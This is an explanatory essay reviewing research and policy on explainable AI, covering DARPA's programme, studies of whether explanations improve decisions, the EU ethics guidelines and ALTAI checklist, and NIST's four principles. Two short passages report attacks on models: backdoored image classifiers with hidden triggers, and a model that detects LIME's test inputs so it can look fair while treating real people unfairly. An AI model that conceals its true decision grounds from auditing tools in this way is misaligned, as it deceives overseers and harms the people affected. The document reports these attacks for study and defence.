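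DARPA expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. A chart in Turek's slides illustrates this by plotting types of machine learning by performance and explainability, from deep learning, with high performance and low explainability, to decision trees, with low performance and high explainability. A second version adds the programme's own techniques. Both are labelled "notional", meaning that the positions are illustrative and not based on measurements.

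Turek also presents a result that seems to go against the chart. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) used an explanation technique to make an image classifier more accurate on images that are hard to tell apart, such as similar species of bird. An ordinary classifier gives the answer with the highest score. Guided Zoom takes the few highest-scoring answers and finds the part of the image that supports each of them. It then compares that evidence with the evidence for the same answer in the training images, and it can change the classifier's answer if the match is poor.

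| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Dogs | 86.9% correct | 88.3% correct |
| Aircraft | 87.5% correct | 88.9% correct |

On the bird images, this removed about 15% of the errors, so research on explanation can also improve accuracy. The trade-off in DARPA's chart may still hold, because the classifier is still a deep network that nobody can read directly. To test the trade-off, researchers would have to compare the network with an interpretable model on the same images.

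In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions. In such cases, a carefully built simple model often does as well as a complicated one. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool. She also pointed out that developers who can read a model notice errors in it and in the data, and can make the next version more accurate.

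Her argument is strongest for decisions about loans, benefits or bail, where the information usually comes in a table. DARPA was mainly interested in images, video and autonomous vehicles. The case for deep networks is much better there, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a readable list of rules about pixels would be of little use. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model on tabular data should have to show what it gains. It can train a simple model on the same records and compare the error rates, which is much better evidence than a notional chart.

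### Independent evidence on people's decisions

Research outside the programme has focused on whether explanations help people make better decisions. The answer depends on whether people who use a system with explanations are compared with people working alone or, as in DARPA's own plan, with people who use the same system without explanations.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have mostly found that explanations add little. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review, describes an early one covering 44 studies from nine papers. Explained AI improved people's performance overall, but adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about classification tasks. People did better with explained AI support, but the explanations were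 not the main reason. The type of explanation made hardly any difference, but the effect varied with the studies' risk of bias, which is a reason for caution about any single striking result.

Results still vary between experiments. In the abstract of another meta-analysis, with 4,589 participants, Haag (2026) notes that some studies report improvements while others find negligible or negative effects.

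The newest large analysis is somewhat more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized improvement that was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But in experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

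The finding about explanations comes from comparing different experiments. The experiments in which the AI gave explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their analysis of such factors does not establish causes. The finding therefore does not overturn Haag's conclusion, but it could still reflect a real change, since a language model's explanation may contain facts and arguments that a heat map cannot convey.

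More elaborate wording does not always help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 30% of the participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was about the same with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

### When explanations help

The independent studies also cast doubt on two of DARPA's lessons. According to the programme, explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 study using three datasets, found instead that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain.

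The lesson about difficulty is also less settled than it appears on DARPA's slide. Zhang et al. (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) for easy decisions but not for difficult ones. An explanation has more room to help on a hard task, but the difficulty can also leave the user unable to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

A better guide may be whether the explanation gives people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. Most readers can already tell a good review from a bad one, and the explanations added little to what the readers' own judgment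 and the AI's prediction together provided.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions when they help people check the answer. Suppose a program reports that a lease forbids pets. If it highlights the relevant clause, the tenant can read it and see whether the program is right. Telling the tenant that the words "animal" and "premises" had the most influence on the answer would not help them check it, even if that were accurate.

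One of the most positive results in the field comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which factory workers inspected electronic products for defects. The median error rate of workers who had heat maps was one-fifth that of workers who saw only the AI's answer. The heat maps may have helped because they direct the worker to a particular spot on a faulty product to check for a scratch or a missing part.

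An explanation of this kind can help even if it is not faithful. The reader can answer the question about pets from the highlighted clause, however the program arrived at its answer. Faithfulness matters more to people examining the model itself. For example, DARPA programme researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in an image. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool detected poisoned classifiers better than automated systems alone did. Users could generate possible triggers with the tool and try them on the classifier, so they did not have to take the explanation on trust.

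## The EU ethics guidelines and their assessment list

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI derived requirements from ethical principles, then wrote a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It had no systems to test, unlike DARPA, which judged explanations by running experiments on the people who used them.

### The group and its three layers of guidance

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out for public comment on 18 December, and the final version followed in April 2019. The group had 52 members from academia, industry and civil society.

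The final text has three layers, each more concrete than the last. The first layer is four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The second is seven requirements that the group derived from those principles. One of them, transparency, covers traceability, explainability and communication. The third layer is an assessment list with questions on each requirement. Explainability appears in all three layers, in different wording each time.

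The draft promised a way for organisations to formally endorse the guidelines. The final version only invites them to use the text voluntarily, so nobody can look up which organisations have committed to explaining their decisions.

### Explicability as an ethical principle

Under the principle of explicability, organisations should make their processes transparent and be open about what their AI systems can do and what they are for. They should also make the systems' decisions explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people those decisions affect directly or indirectly.

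The group justifies the principle by saying that explicability builds users' trust and that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. Suppose a parole board turns down a prisoner because a risk-scoring tool rates her as likely to reoffend, and the tool has counted a conviction belonging to another woman with the same name. She can ask the board to correct the error only if she learns that the conviction affected her score. The group makes the same link under its principle of fairness, which includes the ability to contest decisions and seek redress.

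The need to contest decisions is a more useful reason to require explanations than trust is, because it implies that a good enough explanation lets the person spot a wrong fact or an improper reason. Trust implies no such standard, since an empty explanation can also produce it. The group did not turn either reason into a test.

The principles came largely from AI4People, a forum of experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), Floridi and colleagues compared existing sets of AI principles and found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of their content: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The forum added a fifth, explicability, which means both that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for how it works. The forum argued that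 the other four principles depend on explicability. For example, a hospital that does not understand what a system is doing cannot tell whether the system is harming patients.

Floridi and several of his co-authors also sat on the Commission's group, and the group's draft used the same five principles. The final version drops beneficence as a separate principle and lists accountability as a separate requirement.

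The idea behind explicability was already common, usually under other names. *The Ethics of Transparency and Explanation* (PHG Foundation, 2020) cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin and colleagues, who found an emerging consensus on five principles, including transparency. They counted "explicability", "explainability", "interpretability" and several other words as versions of transparency.

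The group softened the principle between the draft and the final version. In the draft, AI systems were supposed to be understandable to people with different levels of expertise, with no exception for systems that nobody can explain. The final version adds the words "to the extent possible" and a passage on such systems.

### The objection that the principle is misdirected

The philosopher Scott Robbins criticised the principle in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), with the draft guidelines among his targets. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI system made it. A prisoner who is refused parole deserves an explanation whether a person or a machine assessed her. Hardly anyone needs one for a film recommendation, and demanding explanations everywhere would deprive society of many harmless uses of AI.

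Robbins's more serious objection, the "catch", is that an explanation helps only someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. If the prisoner learns that the tool used her postcode, she still has to know whether a postcode is a legitimate reason to keep someone in prison. But if people already have a full list of legitimate considerations, Robbins argues, they can program them as ordinary rules without machine learning, so a principle of explicability would make AI redundant.

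The final guidelines largely address the complaint about harmless uses by making the need for explicability depend on the context and on how serious an error would be.

There are also good replies to the catch. People may know which facts are legitimate to consider without knowing how much weight each should get. A lender may be sure that income, debts and missed payments are legitimate considerations and still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them. Machine learning also produces the short rule lists that Rudin recommends, which people can read. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. A radiologist who sees that a cancer classifier relied on the hospital's name knows at once that something is wrong.

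Kate Vredenburgh offers another defence in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests, which she calls "informed self-advocacy". They need to know the rules so that they can plan around them, and how an organisation applied the rules so that they can object to mistakes. The prisoner with the wrong conviction on her record has this interest even if philosophers never agree on a list of legitimate considerations.

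Cortese and colleagues (2023), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, raise a narrower objection. They accept that explainability matters but regard it as a means of applying the other principles. This seems right, since a system can explain its decisions accurately and still discriminate. If an explanation is a means to an end, other measures might serve the same end when no explanation is available, and the guidelines allow for this.

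### What the transparency requirement asks for

For traceability, organisations should document the data, how it was labelled, the algorithms and the system's decisions. This record should help someone find out why a decision was wrong.

In the guidelines, explainability covers both the technical workings of a system and the human decisions around it. People should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. The organisation using the system should also be able to explain how far it influences the organisation's decisions, why it was designed as it was, and why the organisation uses it. In the parole case, the board would have to explain both how the tool produced the score and how much weight members gave it. Someone who knew only how the tool produced the score could base an appeal on it when the board had ignored it.

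The group says explanations should be timely and suit the expertise of the recipient, who might be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. It also accepts that an organisation may have to trade some accuracy for explainability or the reverse, but it does not say who should decide or on what evidence.

Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its abilities and limits are, such as its level of accuracy.

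### Whether the passages fit together

Taken together, the principle and the requirement make four statements about explaining decisions:

- Organisations should make decisions explainable "to the extent possible".
- An explanation of why a model produced a particular output is not always possible. For such "black boxes", other measures may be necessary, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do.
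- The need for explicability depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The group contrasts poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with systems that assess whether a prisoner should get parole.
- If a system has a significant impact on people's lives, it "should be possible to demand a suitable explanation" of its decision-making process.

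The guidelines are hard to apply to a black box that makes parole recommendations. Because the consequences are severe, the prisoner should be able to demand an explanation. But if nobody can explain the output, the passage on black boxes seems to let the parole board offer something other than an explanation.

The statements are consistent if the severity of the consequences determines when a substitute is acceptable. A shop could then use a black box with good records and a frank description of its limits, but a parole board would have to use a system it could explain. This reading gives every sentence a purpose and fits the group's concern with contesting decisions. But the group never wrote the rule this reading requires, that organisations should not use unexplainable systems for decisions with severe consequences. Its only stated condition for using the substitutes is that the system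 as a whole respects fundamental rights.

A more lenient reading is possible because the demand is for an explanation of the system's "decision-making process". A board could claim to meet it with a general account of how the tool works, what data it uses and how often it is wrong. This reading also makes the statements consistent, but such an account would be of little use to the prisoner, who could learn that the tool considers previous convictions without learning that it had counted someone else's.

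The substitutes help different people. Traceability and auditability help someone with access to the records. An auditor could find the wrong conviction in the log, but the prisoner would need the auditor to look. She would receive information about the tool's accuracy directly, but she couldn't tell from an error rate of 30% whether her own score was wrong.

The group takes a firmer line in its passage on technical methods, where it says that people must be able to understand why a system behaved as it did for the system to be trustworthy. It concedes that this is still an open problem for neural networks, and mentions that a small change in the data can make a network confuse a school bus with an ostrich. If understanding were a strict condition, few neural networks of the time would have qualified.

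The guidelines also leave open whether a post hoc explanation is enough to make a system explainable. The group uses "black box" to mean a model for which nobody can say which combination of inputs led to an output. The passage on explanations does not require anyone to check that an explanation is faithful, so a supplier could fit a black box with a tool that lists influential inputs and claim that the system was explainable.

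### The pilot questions of 2019

The assessment list was meant to put the guidelines into practice. The group warned in its draft that achieving trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", and it published the first list as a pilot for organisations to try. According to the European Commission, the pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The group collected comments through an open survey, detailed interviews with selected organisations, and an online forum. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) records that more than 350 stakeholders took part.

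The pilot list had nine points on explainability, several of them demanding. One was whether the organisation had ensured an explanation of the system's choices that "all users can understand". Taken literally, this is almost impossible for a large service, because some users will always fail to understand even a good explanation. But it set a standard for the explanation, and an organisation would have had to find out what its users understood before it could honestly answer yes.

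The group also asked whether the developers had designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start, and whether they had researched and tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the task. Interpretability here means how far people can follow the model.

The question about the simplest model was the best on the list. An organisation can answer it with evidence if it records the error rates of the simple models it tried. The question also comes early enough to affect the choice of model. A company that has already built its product around a neural network is unlikely to rebuild it with a decision tree to satisfy an assessor.

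### What the final list left out

The group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. It contains two questions on explainability. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions.

| Pilot list, 2019 | ALTAI, 2020 |
|---|---|
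| How far can people understand the system's decisions? | Becomes a question about surveying users |
| Is there an explanation of each outcome that all users can understand? | Becomes a question about whether the organisation explained the decisions to users |
| How far does the system influence the organisation's decisions? | No question under explainability |
| Why does the organisation use this system in this area? | No question under explainability; users should learn the purpose of decisions, under communication |
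| What is the system's business model? | No question under explainability |
| Did the developers design for interpretability from the start? | Dropped |
| Did they try the simplest and most interpretable model? | Dropped |
| Can the organisation analyse and update its training and test data? | No question under explainability; traceability covers the quality of input data |
| Can it examine the model's interpretability after training, or look at its internal workings? | Dropped; traceability covers which model or rules led to a decision |

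The new survey question improves on the pilot list in one respect, because it prompts organisations to survey their users repeatedly. The pilot list covered understanding but did not suggest how to assess it. By repeating the survey, a bank might discover that customers understood its letters until it changed the model. But the survey does not have to test understanding. If the bank only asks customers whether they understand a decision, it will learn how many think they do, and DARPA's psychologists warned that people can be satisfied with a flawed understanding.

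ALTAI has no replacement for the questions on the choice of model, so a developer can now complete the explainability questions without ever having considered an interpretable model. Its traceability questions are stronger. They cover whether the organisation can trace a decision back to the data and to the model or rules behind it, and whether it keeps adequate logs. But knowing which version of a neural network produced a score does not explain why the score was high.

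The wording on communication changed in the same direction. Under the pilot list, the organisation was to inform users of the "reasons and criteria" behind the system's outcomes, while under ALTAI it informs them of the "purpose, criteria and limitations" of the decisions. A parole board could state the purpose of its tool (to estimate the risk of reoffending) without giving a reason for any particular score.

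The two explainability questions also mention only users. In the parole case, the user is the board member who reads the score, and the prisoner is the person it affects. ALTAI's introduction to the questions repeats that affected people should be able to understand and contest decisions, but the board could answer yes to both questions without telling the prisoner anything. ALTAI's questions on unfair outcomes do refer to "subjects", meaning affected people, so the group had a term it could have used here. One question under accountability covers mechanisms for redress, but not what the affected person will know when using them.

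*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the tool, describes how the group responded to the pilot. The group shortened the list, removed overlaps and limited the use of adjectives "open to interpretation". The limit on adjectives may account for some of the cuts, since people can disagree over what "simplest" and "most interpretable" mean. The group could instead have defined the words. Asking whether the developers had compared the model with a named interpretable one, and what they found, would have been precise and no longer than the original question.

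### Answers without a pass mark

Organisations can complete ALTAI as a document or through a web tool. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on hospital AI, counts 63 questions in it and warns that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough for a proper assessment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* advises organisations to involve a mixed team, including developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. The examples do not include people affected by the system, although the group encourages organisations to involve outside stakeholders.

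The web tool uses colour to distinguish questions that only collect a description of the system, questions whose answers generate recommendations, and questions in which the organisation rates its own compliance. It then draws a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements and lists its recommendations. The results are confidential. The group states that they are based on the organisation's own assessment, and it does not guarantee that the system complies with the requirements.

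The two explainability questions set no threshold or standard of evidence. Suppose an insurer sends every customer the sentence "Our system considered many factors in setting your premium" and surveys them once a month. In the survey, 5% of customers can name a factor that affected their premium. The insurer explained its decisions, in a sense, and it surveys its users continuously, so it can answer yes to both questions. ALTAI has no question about what the survey found or what the insurer did about it.

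Other researchers have made similar criticisms. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint that ALTAI has no assessment criteria and leaves businesses to assess themselves. *E-LENS* (2025), which proposes a way to check AI systems against users' requirements, notes the lack of quantitative evaluation for explainability and fairness in particular.

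In the group's defence, it designed ALTAI to help organisations find weaknesses, not to certify products. Inside Global Tech (2020), a legal blog, noted when the list appeared that it was voluntary, that organisations could add or ignore elements, and that there was no certification scheme for advertising adherence. A checklist used privately for learning does not need a pass mark, but the lack of one becomes a problem when a developer publishes its scores as evidence that a system is trustworthy.

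### What happened when people used ALTAI

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians. When the radar detects that a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends a camera image to a neural network. If the network detects a pedestrian, the car brakes. A separate component rejects images that look too different from the training data. The researchers invented a supplier, "Company X", to answer the questions about how an organisation would develop and sell the system.

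They judged the explainability questions relevant. A modern car has many assistance systems, which cannot explain every action to the driver as it happens, but each should be able to explain its actions on request. Such requests might come from drivers, the car manufacturer, courts, insurers and government agencies, among others.

In its short answers, Company X says that SMIRK would log every decision with its camera image and radar data, and that the company would use the logs to explain specific decisions whenever the manufacturer asked. The manufacturer would rely on its standard customer satisfaction surveys to find out whether users understood the decisions.

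Neither answer is convincing. Engineers could replay a logged image and get the same output, which is valuable after an accident. If the car had braked for a shadow, however, the replay would show that the network had detected a pedestrian but not what in the image had caused the error. Borg and colleagues expect the logs to reveal which training data were decisive, but acknowledge that tracing a neural network's behaviour is difficult. The surveys are unconvincing because a driver can be happy with a car without knowing why it braked. The researchers nevertheless concluded that SMIRK could be made to comply with ALTAI, with most of the work needed on safety and robustness.

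Development teams in health projects have tried the assessment list. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) covers three pilots from SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people. One used a smart mirror and sensors to support people with cognitive decline at home, another tracked patients' movements during physical rehabilitation, and the third monitored the health of people with chronic diseases while they travelled. One representative of each pilot completed the ALTAI web tool.

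Transparency received the best result of the seven requirements, but two of the three pilots, the smart mirror and the rehabilitation system, still received a recommendation to survey users about their understanding of the system's decisions. The rehabilitation team also received a recommendation to explain the decisions to end-users, so it had recommendations on both of ALTAI's only two questions about explainability. The diagram alone would have suggested that explanation needed the least attention.

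The diagram is also hard to interpret because, as Rajamäki and colleagues report, ALTAI's developers have not published how each answer contributes to the scores. The recommendations do not clarify the scoring. Technical robustness got the worst overall result, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations on it. The project's partners found the tool easy to use but its recommendations long, repetitive and difficult to apply, so they wrote a shorter list of their own. The paper also suggests that an independent assessor could offer useful insights.

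The same problem appeared in an industrial trial reported in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, in which a mixed business and technical team used the web tool to assess a voice assistant. The assistant scored very well on transparency. It scored lower on human oversight and on social and environmental well-being, but the tool made no recommendations for improving either score.

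Developers can also respond to a low score without changing much. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, which estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Its lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for social and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy. They decided transparency, which had scored higher, needed no changes. That may be fair, but the scores cannot show whether a dentist or the person X-rayed would understand why AgeX estimated an age of 19 rather than 17.

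Testing with users can find problems that a checklist misses. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), researchers showed radiologists and other specialists an AI system's reading of X-rays with an explanation, and asked how much they trusted the two together. The interface made clear that the specialists were dealing with an AI model and an explanation method, and the researchers judged the interface fully consistent with ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight. But the specialists did not fully trust the model, and the researchers concluded that the system was not ready for real use and returned it to the first stage of development.

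These trials are small, and in most of them developers or project partners assessed their own work. They provide good evidence of what it is like to complete ALTAI, but little evidence of whether the systems' explanations are good. Borg and colleagues recommended separate versions of the list for different industries and stages of development. The expert group cannot act on this recommendation because it has disbanded, as Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) note in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*.

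### Being explainable and explaining

Company X could use its logs to explain SMIRK's decisions, but a driver whose car had just braked would still have no explanation. Sovrano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* that much research on explainable AI overlooks this difference. A system is explainable if the information needed for an explanation is available. Explaining is the separate task of selecting and organising that information for a particular person with a particular question.

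In *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani note that a large piece of explainable software can be extremely hard to explain, even to an expert, and that the best explanation may differ between experts. For example, anyone can follow a single path through a decision tree with 4,000 branches, so the tree is explainable in principle, but showing someone the whole tree would explain very little.

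Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani start from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and the expert group's demand that explanations suit the recipient's expertise. They identify three kinds of explanation that people need. For the parole tool, a causal explanation would be that two previous convictions raised the prisoner's score. A justificatory explanation would give the board's grounds for treating convictions as relevant and for using the tool at all. A descriptive explanation would cover what the tool is, what data it holds and what its scores mean. Sovrano et al. argue that current explanation methods usually produce only causal explanations, in one fixed form for everybody, and that this approach cannot meet the law's expectations.

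The expert group's own text supports much of this. Its explainability requirement includes the organisation's reasons for using a system, which are justificatory, and its communication requirement covers the system's abilities and limits, which are descriptive. ALTAI's question about whether the organisation explained the decisions to users does not distinguish between these two kinds of information, so an organisation could answer yes after providing only a heat map or a list of influential factors.

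Sovrano and colleagues instead propose an interactive tool that lets people explore the available information themselves. The prisoner could begin with her score, open the list of convictions behind it, and notice the one that is not hers. A researcher could start from the same score and go on to the training data. To test directly whether the tool's explanations let people contest a decision, the board could give a group of prisoners records with planted errors and count how many errors they find.

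## NIST's four principles of explainable AI

An organisation can answer ALTAI's questions without knowing what makes an explanation good. NIST specialises in measurement, and its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) sets out four properties that a tester would need to measure. A related NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), distinguishes how a system produced an output from what that output means to the user. Neither report creates legal duties, but NIST drew on both for its 2023 risk framework.

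Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems need no explanation. Their principles apply to systems that are intended or required to be explainable, whether or not they use machine learning.

### Four principles and one photograph

Suppose a nature reserve has an app that names the bird in a visitor's photograph. A visitor sends it a picture of a distant aeroplane, and the app answers, "White stork, because of the long, outstretched wings."

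A system meets the **Explanation** principle if it delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. In the bird app, the output is the name of a bird, and the process is everything that underlies it, including the app's design, documentation and data. The principle sets no standard for the quality of an explanation, so the sentence about wings is enough to meet it.

The **Meaningful** principle requires the intended audience to understand the explanation. The visitor can follow a sentence about wings but couldn't use a list of the network's internal values, which the app's developer might prefer. People's needs also change with experience, so a visitor who has used the app all summer may want more detail about how it tells storks from cranes.

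**Explanation Accuracy** requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Other researchers usually call this faithfulness or fidelity. Although there is no stork in the picture, the app's explanation is accurate if the network responded to the shape of the wings and false if it responded to the pale sky.

Under the **Knowledge Limits** principle, a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A bird-identification app clearly breaks this principle if it names a bird when shown a picture without one. It should reply that it could not find a bird. Phillips and colleagues, who use a picture of an apple as their example, count such a reply as both an answer and an explanation. They say the system should also decline to name a bird when a photograph is too blurry, and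 explain that the image quality is the problem.

Those two refusals need different checks. A blurry bird might be any of several species, so the network's confidence in each is low and a minimum confidence level will catch the problem. The aeroplane may pass that check, because a network trained only on birds has to divide its confidence among birds, and long wings could push nearly all of it towards "stork". To catch the aeroplane, the app needs a separate test of whether the picture resembles the network's training data, like the component that rejects unfamiliar images in SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking prototype.

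### A right answer with a false explanation

Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is correct. Broniatowski gives the example of a classifier for telling wolves from huskies that labelled a husky as a wolf because of snow in the background. The mistake was exposed by LIME, a popular explanation tool that blacks out different patches of an image, records how the classifier's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which patches mattered.

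Suppose the classifier relies on snow every time. Its answers and its explanations can then combine in four ways:

| | Accurate explanation: "There is snow in the background" | Inaccurate explanation: "It has a wolf's muzzle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer:** a wolf in snow, labelled "wolf" | The user learns that the classifier was right for a bad reason | Nothing seems wrong, and the fault stays hidden |
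| **Wrong answer:** a husky in snow, labelled "wolf" | The developer learns what to fix | The developer looks for the fault in the wrong place |

A classifier's answer can be correct while its explanation is false, because a separate procedure generates the post hoc explanation. A tester can check the label against the animal in the photograph but has no similar reference for checking the explanation. If every wolf in the test set is standing in snow and every husky on grass, a classifier that relies on snow will score perfectly, whether or not its explanations are accurate, and the fault will appear only when a photograph shows a wolf without snow.

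A dishonest developer can exploit this separation. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on LIME, which tests a model on artificial variations of real cases. The developer builds a model that detects these variations and treats them fairly but still treats real people unfairly. LIME then reports harmless reasons for decisions that the model made on other grounds.

An explanation can leave things out and still be acceptable. The US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits the reason for the warning, so it might score poorly on some measures of accuracy, but people need to act quickly. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow flexibility in how testers measure explanation accuracy. This is sensible for omissions, but extending it to falsehoods would be a mistake. "There is snow in the background" is a short, true explanation of the husky's label, and the need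 for brevity would not justify replacing it with a false one about the muzzle.

Some explanations are true without describing how the system works. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the result, as in "if you had arrived 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train". A tester can check one by making the change and running the system again. Counterfactuals can also protect trade secrets, which someone might otherwise infer by collecting enough of a company's explanations.

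### What testers can measure

Evaluation methods are most developed for meaningfulness. Phillips and colleagues describe prediction tasks, like those in DARPA's programme, and "counterfactual simulation", in which people see an input and its output and predict what the output would be if the input changed. The reserve could show visitors a photograph that the app has labelled "stork" and ask what the app would answer if the bird's wings were folded. Other options are measuring task performance and collecting satisfaction ratings, as DARPA's programme did.

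Different ways of measuring whether an explanation is meaningful can give different results. According to Phillips and colleagues, people in Oregon State's study of a game-playing program were "most accurate" when they had both kinds of explanation. This is true of the participants' written descriptions of the program, but not of all their predictions. A claim that an explanation is meaningful therefore needs to include the measure used.

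Testing a model with people is more reliable than assuming they will benefit from its simplicity. In an experiment that Broniatowski cites, a transparent model with only a few inputs did not improve people's predictions. It may even have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information to process.

Phillips and colleagues write that researchers are still developing measures of explanation accuracy. One approach is to delete the parts of an image that the explanation marks as important and see how far the classifier's score falls. Another is to compare explanations of differently trained models. If a heat map hardly changes when the model changes a great deal, it cannot contain much information about the model. A third approach is to check how often a simplified explanatory model gives the same answers as the original. This is weaker evidence, since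 two models can produce all the same answers through different processes.

Phillips and colleagues offer no method for testing knowledge limits, because they found little work on the subject. A basic test does not seem difficult to design. The reserve could give its app a thousand pictures of aeroplanes, apples and blurry birds and count how many it refuses to name. It would also need to count how many clear pictures of birds the app refuses to name, since an app that never answers would otherwise get a perfect score.

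None of the four principles sets a threshold that a system must meet. When the draft appeared, Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* quoted Phillips as saying, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability". The project's web page, NIST's *AI Research* (2020), still lists plans for a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems, a guide for measurement specialists, and now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates the page.

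### How well people explain their own decisions

Phillips and colleagues also apply the four principles to people. They conclude that people's explanations of their own judgments are "largely unreliable".

In an experiment on "choice blindness", the psychologist Lars Hall and colleagues asked shoppers to taste two jams, choose one, and then taste it again while explaining their choice. The researchers secretly swapped the jams before the second tasting. Most shoppers did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the jam they had just rejected. Other experiments have found that people are wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone.

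The swapped-jam study shows that people can produce a convincing reason for a choice they never made, but not that the reasons people give for their real choices are usually false. Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence that signs of a decision can appear in the brain up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of it. This is less relevant, because a reason can be correct even if the person becomes aware of it late.

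People do little better on the other principles. Having to put a judgment into words can make it worse. People are usually poor at detecting lies when they have to say whether someone is lying, but they can do better on indirect tasks that don't ask for a verdict. Forensic scientists have trouble making their evidence meaningful to jurors. A review found that most of the ways they present it were misleading or easy to misunderstand. Most people, including experts, also misjudge their own ability, though they are somewhat better at knowing when a particular answer is likely to be right. For example, an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if little time has passed and the questioning has not influenced the witness's memory.

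Phillips and colleagues call these results a benchmark for AI systems, but they do not say whether a system should match or exceed it. A developer could use the low human standard to excuse a poor explanation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2020), a US digital rights advocacy group, warned NIST against using people as the baseline. It wanted a "significantly higher standard" for AI because developers have more control over a system than anyone has over a human mind, and because people tend to be less critical of a machine's decisions.

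CDT has the better argument. A tester can remove the snow from a photograph and run the classifier again, but nobody can wipe a parole officer's memory and repeat the hearing with one fact changed, so it is reasonable to expect more of a system that can be tested this way. The comparison with people is still useful to an organisation considering replacing human decision-makers, which should find out whether those affected would get better or worse explanations than they do now. Officials' explanations also have a purpose that the jam experiment does not address, because a parole board's written reasons let an appeal body check the decision against the law and the evidence, even if they are a poor record of what the members were thinking.

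### What changed after public comment

NIST published the draft of the four principles in August 2020 "to stimulate a conversation". It lists 54 submissions in response, including ones from Google, Microsoft, Bank of America and Robert Hoffman, who was on the team that developed DARPA's measures. NIST held a workshop on the subject in January 2021 and published the final version that September.

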